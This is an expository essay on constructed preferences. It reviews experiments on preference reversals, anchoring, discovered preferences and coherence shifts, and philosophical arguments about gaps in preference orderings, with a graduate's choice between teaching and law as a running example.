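# Preferences Formed by Reasoning: Incomplete Values, Reflection and What a Value Learner Can Learn

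## What it means to say that a preference is constructed

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while choosing, answering a question or reasoning, rather than one the person already had and is only reporting. The idea comes from psychological research on decision making in the later twentieth century. It is an alternative to the assumption, common in economics and artificial intelligence, that people already have a finished ranking of outcomes that an observer could discover with enough care.

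A graduate has two job offers, one to teach in a school and one to join a law firm. Teaching looks more useful to her, and law pays better. If a friend asks on Monday which job she prefers, she has no answer. She thinks about it all week, and by Friday she prefers teaching. Either she found out something about herself or she settled something that had been open. The dispute over constructed preferences is largely about which of these happened.

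### Preferences, choices and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent favours X over Y. Someone who wants to teach more than she wants to practise law has a preference in this sense, but wanting to teach is not enough by itself. Her preference is also different from a judgement about which job would in fact be better for her.

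Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and also prefers A to C, has transitive preferences over the three. A preference ordering is a ranking that is transitive throughout. It is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, which makes the pair a tie. A pair with neither a preference nor a tie is a gap. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one with material security and no political freedoms. A gap is easy to mistake for a tie, but slightly improving one option breaks a tie and may not close a gap. The graduate could learn that the law firm pays slightly more than she thought and be no nearer to an answer.

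A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the preferred option always gets the higher number. In the full sense, a higher number also always means a preference, and equal numbers always mean a tie. Only a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function in this sense, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so they can't represent a pair that the ranking leaves uncompared. With an incomplete ranking, a utility function can at most give the preferred option the higher number wherever there is a preference. Some pairs will then have different numbers even though neither option is preferred.

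A choice is an action, and it may or may not express a preference. Economists have often tried to avoid this distinction. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, and the simplest version of this "revealed preference" approach counts X as at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. Suppose the law firm wants a reply by noon and the graduate, still undecided, signs. By this definition the law job is now at least as good as the teaching job for her. An observer who knew what she would pick from every possible set of options would always get a complete ranking, because she has to pick something each time. We can therefore only ask whether people's preferences have gaps if we treat preferences as states of mind. People also have preferences between things nobody can choose between, such as winning one lottery prize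 and winning another, which is an independent reason to treat preferences this way.

Preferences are states of mind, so observing them requires some procedure, such as asking people to choose, name a price or give a rating. These procedures are called elicitation. Theories of rational choice require procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking must yield the same ranking. Weight meets this requirement, because two objects rank in the same order whether one compares them on a pan balance or weighs them separately on a scale.

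### Three umpires

In 1990 Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used an old joke about three baseball umpires to lay out the possible views of preference. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third objects that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a review of the research, opens with the passage.

The umpire who calls them as he sees them stands for the view that preferences are facts, like body temperature, which people report as best they can, perhaps with some bias. The umpire who calls them as they are stands for the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. Both views assume that a preference exists before anyone asks about it, but they differ over how well the person can know it. The third umpire stands for the view that people commonly construct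 their preferences in the process of elicitation. Tversky and Thaler thought the experiments fitted this view best, chiefly because people who choose one gamble over another will often put a higher price on the one they turned down. Slovic adds that people do not read their preferences off a "master list" when a decision is important, complex or unfamiliar, as decisions about jobs and careers can be.

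The "nothing" in the joke overstates the position, since the graduate had firm views about usefulness and money before anyone asked her anything. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and so must construct specific preferences from more basic values. On this view, the umpire has a rule book that covers most pitches and has to decide the rest himself.

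### Three claims

Put more carefully, the constructive view consists of three claims, and its critics often object to only one of them.

- The gap claim: what a person holds before reasoning does not rank every pair of options.
- The extension claim: by reasoning, she can extend what she holds into a ranking that covers pairs she had left open.
- The openness claim: what she held beforehand did not already fix that ranking.

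The openness claim uses "fix" in a logical sense, not a causal one. Perhaps anyone who knew that the graduate's mother was a teacher could have predicted on Monday which career she would choose. That would not mean her values already ranked teaching above law.

The gap claim is the least controversial, at least in its mild forms. A person choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four, and usually hasn't ranked them.

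For the extension claim, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning might go in three steps, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. The graduate first evaluates both jobs by each of her values separately, and finds that teaching is more useful and law pays better. Then she commensurates, working out how much usefulness is worth how much pay in this situation. This gives her an ordering, but leaves open any pairs of options for which she can't work out the trade-off. Finally she decides, acting on the ordering she has, even if it is incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people do not go through all this every time, because habit lets them skip steps.

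The openness claim depends on what happens in the middle step. If the graduate already had weights for usefulness and pay, commensurating them is arithmetic, and anyone who could do the sum could have found the result on Monday. Robert Nozick denied in 1981 that people start with such weights. "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights," he wrote, and on his account deciding is partly a matter of assigning them. A 1986 theorem by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause lends this some support. They showed that if a person ranks the options separately by each of her values, no rule meeting four plausible-looking conditions will combine those rankings into a complete and transitive overall one. But the rankings in their theorem include no information about how much each value matters. A person who had that information could escape the result, so the theorem does not establish Nozick's point.

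### Gaps that reasoning can and cannot close

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies incomplete preferences by what happens when someone tries to complete them. This classification shows how a person could accept the gap and extension claims but reject the openness claim.

Some gaps are uniquely resolvable, meaning there is exactly one way to close them. Suppose the graduate cares more about being home when her daughter gets back from school than about anything else in a job. She has read that the law firm works until eight but hasn't yet connected the two. When she does, she will prefer teaching, because that is the only preference her values allow. Other gaps are multiply resolvable. Suppose she is drawn to law by its intellectual difficulty and to teaching by its usefulness, and has never had to trade one for the other. She might reason carefully, make no mistake, and end up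 preferring either job. Still other gaps are irresolvable, and no amount of reasoning closes them. The encyclopedia's examples include the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, losses so different in kind that a person may be unable to say which she would prefer.

Someone who believes that all gaps are uniquely resolvable can agree that people start with incomplete rankings and complete them by reasoning, but denies that the reasoning creates any part of the ranking. Irresolvable gaps are a different problem because they limit the extension claim. People can still act when they have such gaps, since, as the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out, they may stop deliberating and decide while the conflict among their values is unresolved. So the graduate's signature on a contract would not show that she had closed her gap, let alone how she had closed it.

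Many economists hold the position that accepts reasoning and rejects openness. In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden describes behavioural economists who try to recover people's real preferences by correcting for their errors. He argues that they picture each person as containing a rational agent with some mode of valid reasoning that yields the same preferences in every context. These preferences need not be stored anywhere, as long as sound reasoning always leads to the same ones.

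For this reason the word "constructed" can mislead. In *Values and preferences*, Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) distinguish two meanings that researchers give it. The first is that a preference changes across contexts. They think preferences are always constructed in this sense, because context affects nearly every part of judging and choosing. The second is that a person calculates the preference at the time of choice, which they think is true of many preferences and a matter of degree. Neither meaning implies openness. A diner who adds up a long bill calculates the total on the spot, but the total was already settled. Her answer might also vary with the noise in the restaurant, but only because she sometimes makes mistakes in adding.

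It seems likely that the openness claim is true of some pairs of options and false of others. Daniel Kahneman took roughly this view in letters that Sugden published in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024). Kahneman thought people can often tell which of their conflicting answers better expresses their true self, for instance the one they gave when calm. But he also thought there were problems "for which the true self has no answer". It is hard to know which kind of problem one is facing. The graduate arrives at teaching after a week's thought whether her gap was uniquely or multiply resolvable. The two cases differ in whether she could have arrived at law without error, and she can't repeat the week to find out.

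### Four things that resemble construction

The case closest to a constructed preference is a preference that a person already has but doesn't know about. The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people have coherent preferences all along and discover them through practice, given enough incentive. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017) formalised this idea in *Preference Discovery*. Their motivating example was celeriac, which one of the three had never eaten and wrongly expected to dislike. Their agent, Alice, has a stable and complete ranking of foods, represented by a utility function with true parameters B, which she does not know. At each time t she acts on an estimate, Bᵗ, and she can correct her estimate for a food only by eating it. Since she never buys what she expects to dislike, some of her mistakes last for life, even after her choices have settled into a steady pattern.

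Alice can be wrong about her own tastes. In the model, the size of her error is the utility of the best basket she could have bought minus the utility of the one she did buy, both measured by B. If the graduate's gap is multiply resolvable, she has no B to be wrong about, though she may be ignorant of other things, such as what junior lawyers do all day. Delaney and colleagues distinguish learning about the options from learning about one's tastes, and they model only learning about tastes.

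Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence for Plott's hypothesis mixed. Sugden and his co-workers found that people often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice after repeated practice with real incentives. By contrast, *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary from marketing research, grants that people often construct preferences but argues that laboratory experiments may exaggerate how often they do so and that many everyday preferences are stable. Neither stability nor instability shows much about openness, since a person who constructs a preference once and then keeps it will afterwards look exactly like a person who discovered one.

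Noise differs from a gap in preferences because a noisy chooser has a preference and sometimes fails to act on it. Machine-learning researchers usually model noise with the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best option. Suppose that the graduate, pressed for an answer once a week, says "teaching" about half the time. Under the rule, either the jobs are worth exactly the same to her or she is choosing at random. The rule cannot represent a gap in her preferences that leads her to rely on a different value from week to week. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a formal version of this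 point. A fully rational person can look error-prone when forced to state a preference between options she cannot compare, for example if she has several scales of value and the weights she puts on them vary at random from one answer to the next.

Tastes also change over time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) rightly treats this as separate from construction. If the graduate prefers teaching at twenty-five and law at forty, one ranking has replaced another, whereas construction creates a ranking where there was none. The two are harder to distinguish in the data. People tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, which psychologists classify as preference change. But by Kanwal and Tran's account of the research, this happens most when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, so some of it may be construction.

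Finally, constructing a preference is different from being manipulated by others. Fischhoff and colleagues write that people who are working out what they want look for cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. A friend who describes an ordinary day in her classroom gives the graduate material to reason with, and so does a recruiter who hides how many junior lawyers quit within a year. The graduate constructs a preference in both cases, but only the recruiter manipulates her. He could also have manipulated someone whose mind was already made up. Kanwal and Tran conclude from the psychological research that elicitation is an intervention in how preferences form. If so, the friend who asked on Monday was not a neutral observer, but that does not make her question manipulative.

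## Evidence that people form preferences while being asked

If people already had complete rankings and only reported them when asked, they would give equivalent answers to equivalent questions, apart from occasional mistakes. Psychologists have tested this since the late 1960s, starting with simple gambles. A simple gamble has so few parts that an experimenter can work out which of them a person is attending to.

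### Preference reversals

In 1968 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people attend to different parts of a bet depending on what they are asked. People rely mostly on the chances of winning and losing when they choose between bets or rate how attractive one is, but mostly on the amounts of money when they name a price. Slovic and Lichtenstein thought that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downward for the odds, but that this adjustment is too rough to remove the influence of the starting point. If so, there should be pairs of bets for which a person chooses one but puts a higher price on the other.

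Lichtenstein and Slovic found such pairs in experiments with students. A typical pair consisted of a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", with a low probability of a large one. They then tested the idea on gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, who behaved much as the students had (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972).

| | Chance of winning | Amount won | Chance of losing | Amount lost |
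|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 | 12 chips | 1/12 | 24 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 | 79 chips | 10/12 | 5 chips |

Both bets gain the player an average of 9 chips per play, with each chip worth 25 cents. Each gambler first chose between the bets and later stated the lowest price at which she would sell each one. According to Slovic, the gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of them asked a higher price for the $ bet. Among those who had chosen the P bet, the figure was 87%. If exactly half chose each bet, it was about 89% among those who had chosen the $ bet. So an observer could learn almost nothing from a gambler's choice about which bet she would price higher.

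Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she prefers the P bet but values the $ bet at 20 chips and the P bet at 10. An experimenter sells her the $ bet for 20 chips, swaps it for the P bet, which she prefers, and buys the P bet back for 10. She is now 10 chips poorer and holds neither bet, so the experimenter can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people persisted in their answers and that experimenters could exploit them this way.

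In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly. They had economists run the study, strengthened the incentives, allowed people to say they were indifferent, controlled for income and the order of the questions, and tested whether people were treating the prices as a bargaining move. To their surprise, the reversals persisted. Reilly, another sceptical economist, put the money on a desk in front of each participant and raised the possible losses. He found somewhat fewer reversals, but still a substantial number.

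### What goes wrong in a reversal

A preference reversal could occur because the person's preferences are circular or because the prices she states don't match her preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) found a way to distinguish these causes in *The causes of preference reversal*.

Suppose a woman chooses the bet with the high probability of winning (H) over the bet with the low probability (L), but prices L at $10 and H at $4. If each price is the sum she finds exactly as good as the bet, her preferences form a circle: she prefers H to L, is indifferent between L and $10, prefers $10 to $4, and is indifferent between $4 and H. So either her preferences really are circular or at least one of the prices is inaccurate.

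The experimenters added a third option, a fixed sum of cash between the two prices, say $7. The woman also chooses between H and $7 and between L and $7. Together with her earlier choice of H over L, these two choices show what went wrong.

| H or $7? | L or $7? | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | L | Her choices are circular (H over L, L over $7, $7 over H), and both prices agree with them |
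| $7 | $7 | She overpriced L: she asked $10 for it but takes $7 instead |
| H | L | She underpriced H: she asked $4 for it but turns down $7 to keep it |
| H | $7 | She overpriced L and underpriced H |

Between 40% and 50% of the answers were reversals, the usual rate. Only about 10% of these reversals came from circular choices. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, meaning that choosing and pricing gave different rankings. Overpricing of L alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the reversals. Some theorists had tried to explain reversals by dropping the assumption that preferences are transitive, but that could explain only the small share that came from circular choices.

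"Overpricing" here means pricing a bet above the sum that the person would take in its place, without implying that the choice was right and the price wrong. A defender of finished rankings could still argue that the price was wrong. Most people's choices fitted a single ranking, so perhaps choices reflect that ranking and prices measure it poorly. This is a fair reply to the gambling experiments alone, which show only that choices and prices can't both reflect the same ranking.

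### Compatibility and prominence

Tversky, Slovic and their co-workers proposed that people overprice the bet with the large prize because of what they called scale compatibility. People give more weight to a feature when it is in the same units as the answer. The prize and the price are both in dollars, but people have to translate a probability into dollars, which takes effort and introduces error.

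The hypothesis implies that reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky gave people six pairs of bets, three with cash prizes and three with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to all the cinemas in town. Reversals fell from 41% for the cash bets to 24% for the others. In another experiment, Schkade and Johnson used a computer to record how long people looked at each part of a bet. People who produced reversals spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. The others divided their time similarly in both tasks.

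Compatibility should also produce reversals when there is no gamble, and it does. Tversky and his co-workers offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In direct choice 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one. Neither task looks random, since about three-quarters of the answers favored the earlier payment in choice and about three-quarters favored the later one in pricing. This helps rule out noise as an explanation. The casino results left that explanation open, because gamblers could have really valued the $ bet more and chosen almost at random.

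The 24% of reversals that remained with non-monetary prizes need some other explanation. Some may occur because people choosing between two options tend to go by whichever attribute they consider more important. In experiments that Slovic published in 1975, people first adjusted pairs of options until the two were equally good, for example by setting a typist's speed so that it made up for her errors. When they later chose between the matched options, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important attribute, such as the more accurate typist.

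In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic turned this into a general hypothesis that the more prominent attribute weighs more in choosing than in matching. One of their problems compared two highway safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives than programme Y but cost more for each life saved. Given the full description, 67% of people chose X. Other groups did a matching task, in which one number was missing and they had to fill it in so that the programmes were equally attractive. Their choices can be inferred from these numbers. For example, if someone says X would be just as good as Y at $40 million, she should choose Y when X costs $55 million, as it did in the full description. By this reasoning, only 4% of the people in the matching groups would have chosen X.

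This result weakens the reply that people's choices reveal their ranking while the prices they state distort it. Choosing is a simple way to express a preference, but it also makes it easy to avoid a trade-off. People can choose the programme that saves more lives, which is easy to justify to themselves and others, without deciding how much money a life saved is worth. Matching requires them to decide this, and most of their answers favoured Y. It is hard to see why one of these responses should count as revealing the ranking and the other as distorting it.

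People can give different answers in two tasks because the tasks ask about different things. A person can consistently think that a painting is worth more than a photograph and still want the photograph on her wall. Lemli and Landy (2025) designed the experiments in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* partly to avoid this problem. Across three studies, 500 people judged which of two cancer treatment programmes was more ethical to fund, one with better odds of survival or one with less suffering. In the matching task, people said how many more survivors would justify the extra suffering, which answers the same ethical question as choosing a programme. They still gave survival more weight when they matched the programmes than when they chose between them or rated them, both when different people did the different tasks and when the same people did all of them.

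These experiments fit the prominence hypothesis less well. The hypothesis says that the more prominent attribute weighs more in choice, so relief from suffering must have been more prominent than survival, but many people would say the opposite. Lemli and Landy discuss another possibility, that people give more weight to numerical attributes that need calculation when they match, and to attributes with an immediate emotional pull when they choose or rate. On either explanation, the weight people give to survival depends on how they are asked.

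### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether consistent answers, without reversals, show that a person had a preference all along.

In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down the last two digits of her social security number as a price in dollars and said whether she would buy each product at that price. Then she stated the most she would pay. A random device determined whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum would decide a real sale. Students whose numbers were above the median stated values 57% to 107% higher than the rest. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.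 Psychologists call a number that shifts a later judgement towards it an anchor.

However, individual students priced the goods in a sensible order. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. An economist who saw the prices but not the social security numbers would have concluded that the students were willing to pay more for better goods.

The students may simply have been unsure what the goods were like or what they could resell them for, so the next experiments used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which had no market price and which people could sample in full. After 132 people heard 30 seconds of it, some were asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, some were asked the same about 50 cents, and the rest were asked nothing. They all then stated the least they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. A computer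 drew a price at random, and anyone who had asked for less heard the noise and was paid the drawn price, so it was best to state one's true minimum.

People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. Those with no anchor asked for 44, so most of the effect came from the high anchor. All the groups asked for more money for longer noises, in the same proportions. After nine rounds, the groups were no closer together than at the start.

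A third experiment, with longer noises and payments ten times as large, shows how the order comes about. Some people priced the shortest noise first and others the longest. On average, people asked $5.16 for ten minutes of noise when it came first and $7.15 when it came last, after two shorter noises. People seem to have had little idea what to ask in the first round, whichever noise they heard. Afterwards they knew they should ask more for longer noises, and they adjusted from the price they had already given.

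Ariely and colleagues suggest that people come to a product with a range of acceptable prices. A shopper might be certain to buy an ordinary bottle of wine below $5 and certain not to buy it above $30, but have no settled preference in between. She is not indifferent at $20, because then a one-dollar discount would persuade her to buy, and it does not. If she agrees to pay $25, for whatever reason, she will also agree to pay $25 for a better wine, since she has already accepted that price for a worse one. If she remembers all her earlier choices and cares about transitivity, her choices will never violate it, even if the first was arbitrary.

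So consistent answers do not show that a preference existed beforehand. Similarly, the economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that shoppers who spent their budgets at random would still, as a group, buy less of a good when its price rose. To judge whether someone already had a preference, it helps to know how she, or people much like her, would have answered from a different starting point, as well as the pattern of her answers.

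The arbitrariness had limits. At the end of the third experiment, people ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. Their social security numbers had changed their prices but not these rankings. People could compare the noise with other annoyances, but they lacked a rate of exchange between noise and money.

In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked whether people might also be unsure if an experience is good or bad. Students heard their professor read a minute of Walt Whitman's poetry. Those whose social security numbers ended in an odd digit then considered whether they would attend a 15-minute reading if the professor paid them, and those with an even digit considered whether they would pay to attend. Both questions were printed on the same page, so everyone could see that chance had decided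 which one they answered. Afterwards, 49% of those who had considered paying would attend for free, against 9% of those who had considered being paid. The question changed the answer for a large minority, but it did not turn a bad experience into a good one for most people, since the average student in both groups still wanted compensation ($1.13 in one group and $4.46 in the other).

Later research suggests that anchors have weaker effects than these experiments imply. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), found very little anchoring in the prices people set on ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and got a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. When Li, Maniadis and Sedikides pooled the available studies in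 *Anchoring in Economics* (2021), the average effect was moderate and varied considerably between studies. The size of the effect matters less for the argument about consistency than for predicting prices, because the argument requires only some cases in which an arbitrary first answer leads to an orderly series. But smaller effects suggest that many people's ranges are narrower than a factor of three.

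### Were the preferences there to discover?

Charles Plott still believed that people have preferences after he and Grether tried and failed to remove preference reversals. He argued that people discover their preferences through practice, a view known as the discovered preference hypothesis, and he attributed the reversals to inexperience. In his view, people answer impulsively when a task is unfamiliar and little is at stake, so most laboratory experiments test them before they have had enough practice to discover what they prefer.

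The best evidence for Plott's view comes from markets. According to Slovic, preference reversals persisted when Knez and Smith let people trade bets with one another. But Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

It is less clear that the people in these markets discovered a ranking they already had. Someone who loses money whenever her prices disagree with her choices has good reason to make them agree, and she can do so by changing either one. The penalty therefore gives her a reason to have a single ranking, but not to have any particular one. If she had been discovering an existing ranking, she should have ended up with the same one wherever she started, and the disappearance of reversals does not show that.

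Ariely and colleagues came closer to testing this by having 53 students bid in groups for the chance to be paid for listening to the noise. The three lowest bidders heard it and received the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. Over nine rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, as one would expect if people were learning, but groups with different anchors did not move towards each other. The average payment was 8 cents in the groups with the low anchor and 59 cents in those with the high one. The students were learning from others in their group, who had all started from the same arbitrary number.

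This counts against Plott's hypothesis for annoying noises, though nine rounds in under half an hour is not much practice. It is weaker evidence about familiar goods, which people have had years to learn about. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) proposes that people construct preferences when they are new to something and develop stable ones with experience. This middle position seems about right on the evidence. For example, a man buying his first pushchair doesn't know whether to want a heavy one, which might be more stable, or a light one, which might be easier to steer. But a mother who has owned a heavy one is certain that she wants a light one.

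Hoeffler and Ariely also asked what kind of experience makes preferences stable. Their 84 students evaluated noises that varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and a second also heard them. A third chose between pairs in which one noise was plainly the worse deal, and a fourth between pairs that required a real trade-off, such as more points for a louder noise. Everyone then made the same 45 comparisons between new noises. Preferences stabilised fastest in people who had faced real trade-offs. If experience only taught people how much they disliked each noise, hearing the noises should have been enough to produce most of this effect. A supporter of Plott could reply that hard choices are how people discover preferences they already have. But the result is at least what one would expect if making trade-offs is part of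 how people form those preferences.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar, defended the idea of existing preferences in a different way in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He accepted that people construct many of their answers in experiments, but argued that researchers had concentrated on easily manipulated influences, such as the set of options. He argued that people also have inherent preferences, which may lie dormant until they encounter the right product. Someone who had never imagined a certain kind of device may like it at once and go on liking it, and it is hard to attribute that to how it was described to her.

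Inherent preferences of this kind are compatible with most of the evidence that people construct preferences when asked, because someone can be disposed to enjoy a thing without having ranked it against everything else. The graduate choosing between teaching and law may be disposed to love being in a classroom before anyone asks her about it, but there may be no fact about how much salary that is worth to her. Similarly, the anchors changed how much money students asked for to listen to the noise but not how they ranked it among other annoyances, so the students may have had a settled view of how annoying the noise was but not of how much money would make up for it.

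### How people arrive at an answer

Preference reversals and anchoring effects show that the question affects the answer, but not how people get from one to the other. Psychologists have offered three accounts of this process.

In 1993, before Simonson defended inherent preferences, he, Shafir and Tversky proposed that people choose by looking for reasons, and that different questions bring to mind different aspects of the options and therefore different reasons. This would explain why people choose by the prominent attribute, since being better on the attribute that matters most is a good reason to choose an option. It also fits an experiment by Irwin, Slovic and co-workers in which people compared cleaner air with a better computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air, for which they had stronger and nobler reasons, but put a higher cash value on the computer, for which they could more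 easily think of a price. Of the participants, 41% reversed their preference in this way.

In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson explain preferences with query theory. On this theory, a person deciding whether she wants something silently asks herself a series of questions and answers them from memory. She usually recalls the points on one side before turning to the other, and the task determines which side comes first. A homeowner setting a price thinks first of the house's good features, while a buyer may start with its faults. The order matters because recalling reasons on one side temporarily makes opposing reasons harder to recall, so she finds fewer of them.

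Stephen Hoch had tested this in the 1980s by asking people to give reasons why they would buy a consumer product in the future and why they would not. Half began with the reasons for buying and half with the reasons against. People produced more reasons for whichever side they considered first, and those who began with reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy. When Hoch left an interval between the reasons and the prediction, this effect on predictions disappeared, as it should if the cause is a temporary block on memory. After the interval, the reasons people had given second had more influence on their predictions.

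The third account is that people adjust their values to fit the decision as it takes shape. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak develop this account in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*. They compare the mind to a network in which compatible considerations strengthen each other and weaken conflicting ones until the network settles. They call the resulting changes coherence shifts.

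Their experiments used a choice that resembles the graduate's. Eighty students first rated features of jobs, such as a short commute or a private office, before they knew of any offers. Then they received two offers, each with two good and two bad features. One firm had a short commute and private offices, and the other paid more and gave longer holidays. After choosing, students rated the good features of their chosen job more highly than before and those of the rejected job less highly. Their ratings of how much each feature mattered also tended to shift in favor of their choice, except for salary.

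Psychologists had long known that people play up a choice once they have committed to it, so a second experiment collected ratings before commitment. In it, 80 students were told to wait before deciding, because a corporation might buy one of the firms and cancel its new jobs. They rated the features while they waited, and only then said which way they were leaning. Among students who went on to choose the job with higher pay, the ratings had by then shifted almost as far as they ever would. Students who chose the other job showed no reliable shift before they decided. The experiment therefore supports the claim that shifts help to produce decisions, but only for students who chose the higher-paid job.

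The shifts also fade quickly. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) repeated the job experiment and asked for the ratings again a week later. On a scale from −5 to +5, students' ratings favoured their chosen job by 0.41 before they knew of the offers, by 0.95 when they decided and by 0.10 after a week. Their ratings of each feature's importance followed this pattern less closely. In a further experiment the shifts disappeared within 15 minutes. In the noise experiment, the first price did govern the later ones, but those were answers to nearly the same question within a single session, and consistency required people to keep them in line with the first. By the time the students gave their last ratings, the firms had moved out of state, and the students' earlier decisions didn't commit them to a view about commuting.

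### Which of these processes are reasoning?

Evidence that questions change answers is not enough to show that people extend their preferences by reasoning. Anchoring shows that people had no fixed price to report, but not that they reasoned their way to one, because a social security number is not a reason to pay $56 for a keyboard and no student would have given it as a reason.

Choosing by reasons is the clearest case of reasoning among the three accounts, even when it is done badly. Someone who picks the safety programme that saves more lives has a relevant consideration in mind, and she could state it and hear objections to it. Weber and Johnson think that all choices rest on reasons in a sense, since memory always supplies points for and against, though people need not be aware of asking for them. This is a very broad use of "reason". They also report that a supermarket sold more French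 wine on days when it played French music, and that most customers denied any influence. The music may have brought France to mind, but these customers had not weighed anything they would recognise as a reason.

Hoch's experiment falls in between. Each point that people recalled was a reason for or against buying, and they took both sides into account. The order of the points made the difference, but it was not itself a reason. Still, human reasoning always has some order, and no one can hold every consideration in mind at once. It would be too strict to say that a person hasn't reasoned just because she might have reached a different conclusion by starting elsewhere. Her conclusion depended partly on her reasons and partly on an accident, and considering the points again in the other order would be a sensible check.

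Coherence shifts are the hardest to classify. In ordinary reasoning a person moves from what she values to a conclusion, but here the emerging conclusion also changes what she values. This could be seen as rationalisation or as the assigning of weights that Nozick described. The first job experiment fits rationalisation better. To push students towards one of the jobs, Simon and colleagues told them that it was in a lively part of town with good shops and restaurants, and most of them chose it. Their ratings of the job's other features also rose, although a lively neighbourhood is no reason to think better of, for example, a private office.

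## Preference orderings with gaps

If people form preferences by reasoning, they must start with some pairs of options unranked. Standard decision theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that preferences are complete. Many economists define a rational person as someone whose preferences are complete and transitive. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built expected utility theory on the completeness assumption in the 1940s, but they granted that it might be more realistic to allow for pairs that a person can neither rank nor call equally desirable. The mathematician Robert Aumann doubted that rationality requires completeness. When people cannot rank two options, he asked, "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?" In 1962 he worked out a version of expected utility theory that does not assume completeness.

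Aumann's doubt matters only if gaps differ from ties. The two are hard to tell apart by asking, since a person with either one will say that they have no preference.

### The small-improvement argument

T is the graduate's teaching job, L is the law job, and T+ is the teaching job with a slightly higher salary. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s that a small improvement like this can reveal a gap in a preference ordering. The argument has four premises.

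1. She does not prefer T to L or L to T.
2. She prefers T+ to T.
3. She does not prefer T+ to L.
4. If T and L were exactly tied for her, she would prefer T+ to L.

The third and fourth premises imply that T and L are not tied. Since she doesn't prefer either of them, she has a gap.

The fourth premise follows from transitivity. Suppose T and L are tied. T+ is at least as good as T for her, and T is at least as good as L, so T+ is at least as good as L. If L were also at least as good as T+, then T would be too, since T is at least as good as L. That contradicts her preference for T+ over T, so she prefers T+ to L.

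One objection is that people can't notice very small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first cup from the last. Similarly, L's value to the graduate might lie between those of T and T+, too close to either for her to notice a difference, although she notices the difference between T and T+. She would then give all the answers in the argument without having a gap in her preferences.

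This explanation works only for small improvements. If L is within one noticeable difference of both teaching jobs, those jobs are at most two noticeable differences apart. The graduate notices a single raise, so two raises of the same value should make her prefer teaching. If she is still undecided after four, the explanation fails.

A more serious objection is that she may already rank the jobs, or have them exactly tied, without knowing it. The first and third premises would then describe what she can report, not what she prefers. For example, if she strongly preferred law without realizing it, a small raise for teachers would neither overturn that preference nor reveal it to her.

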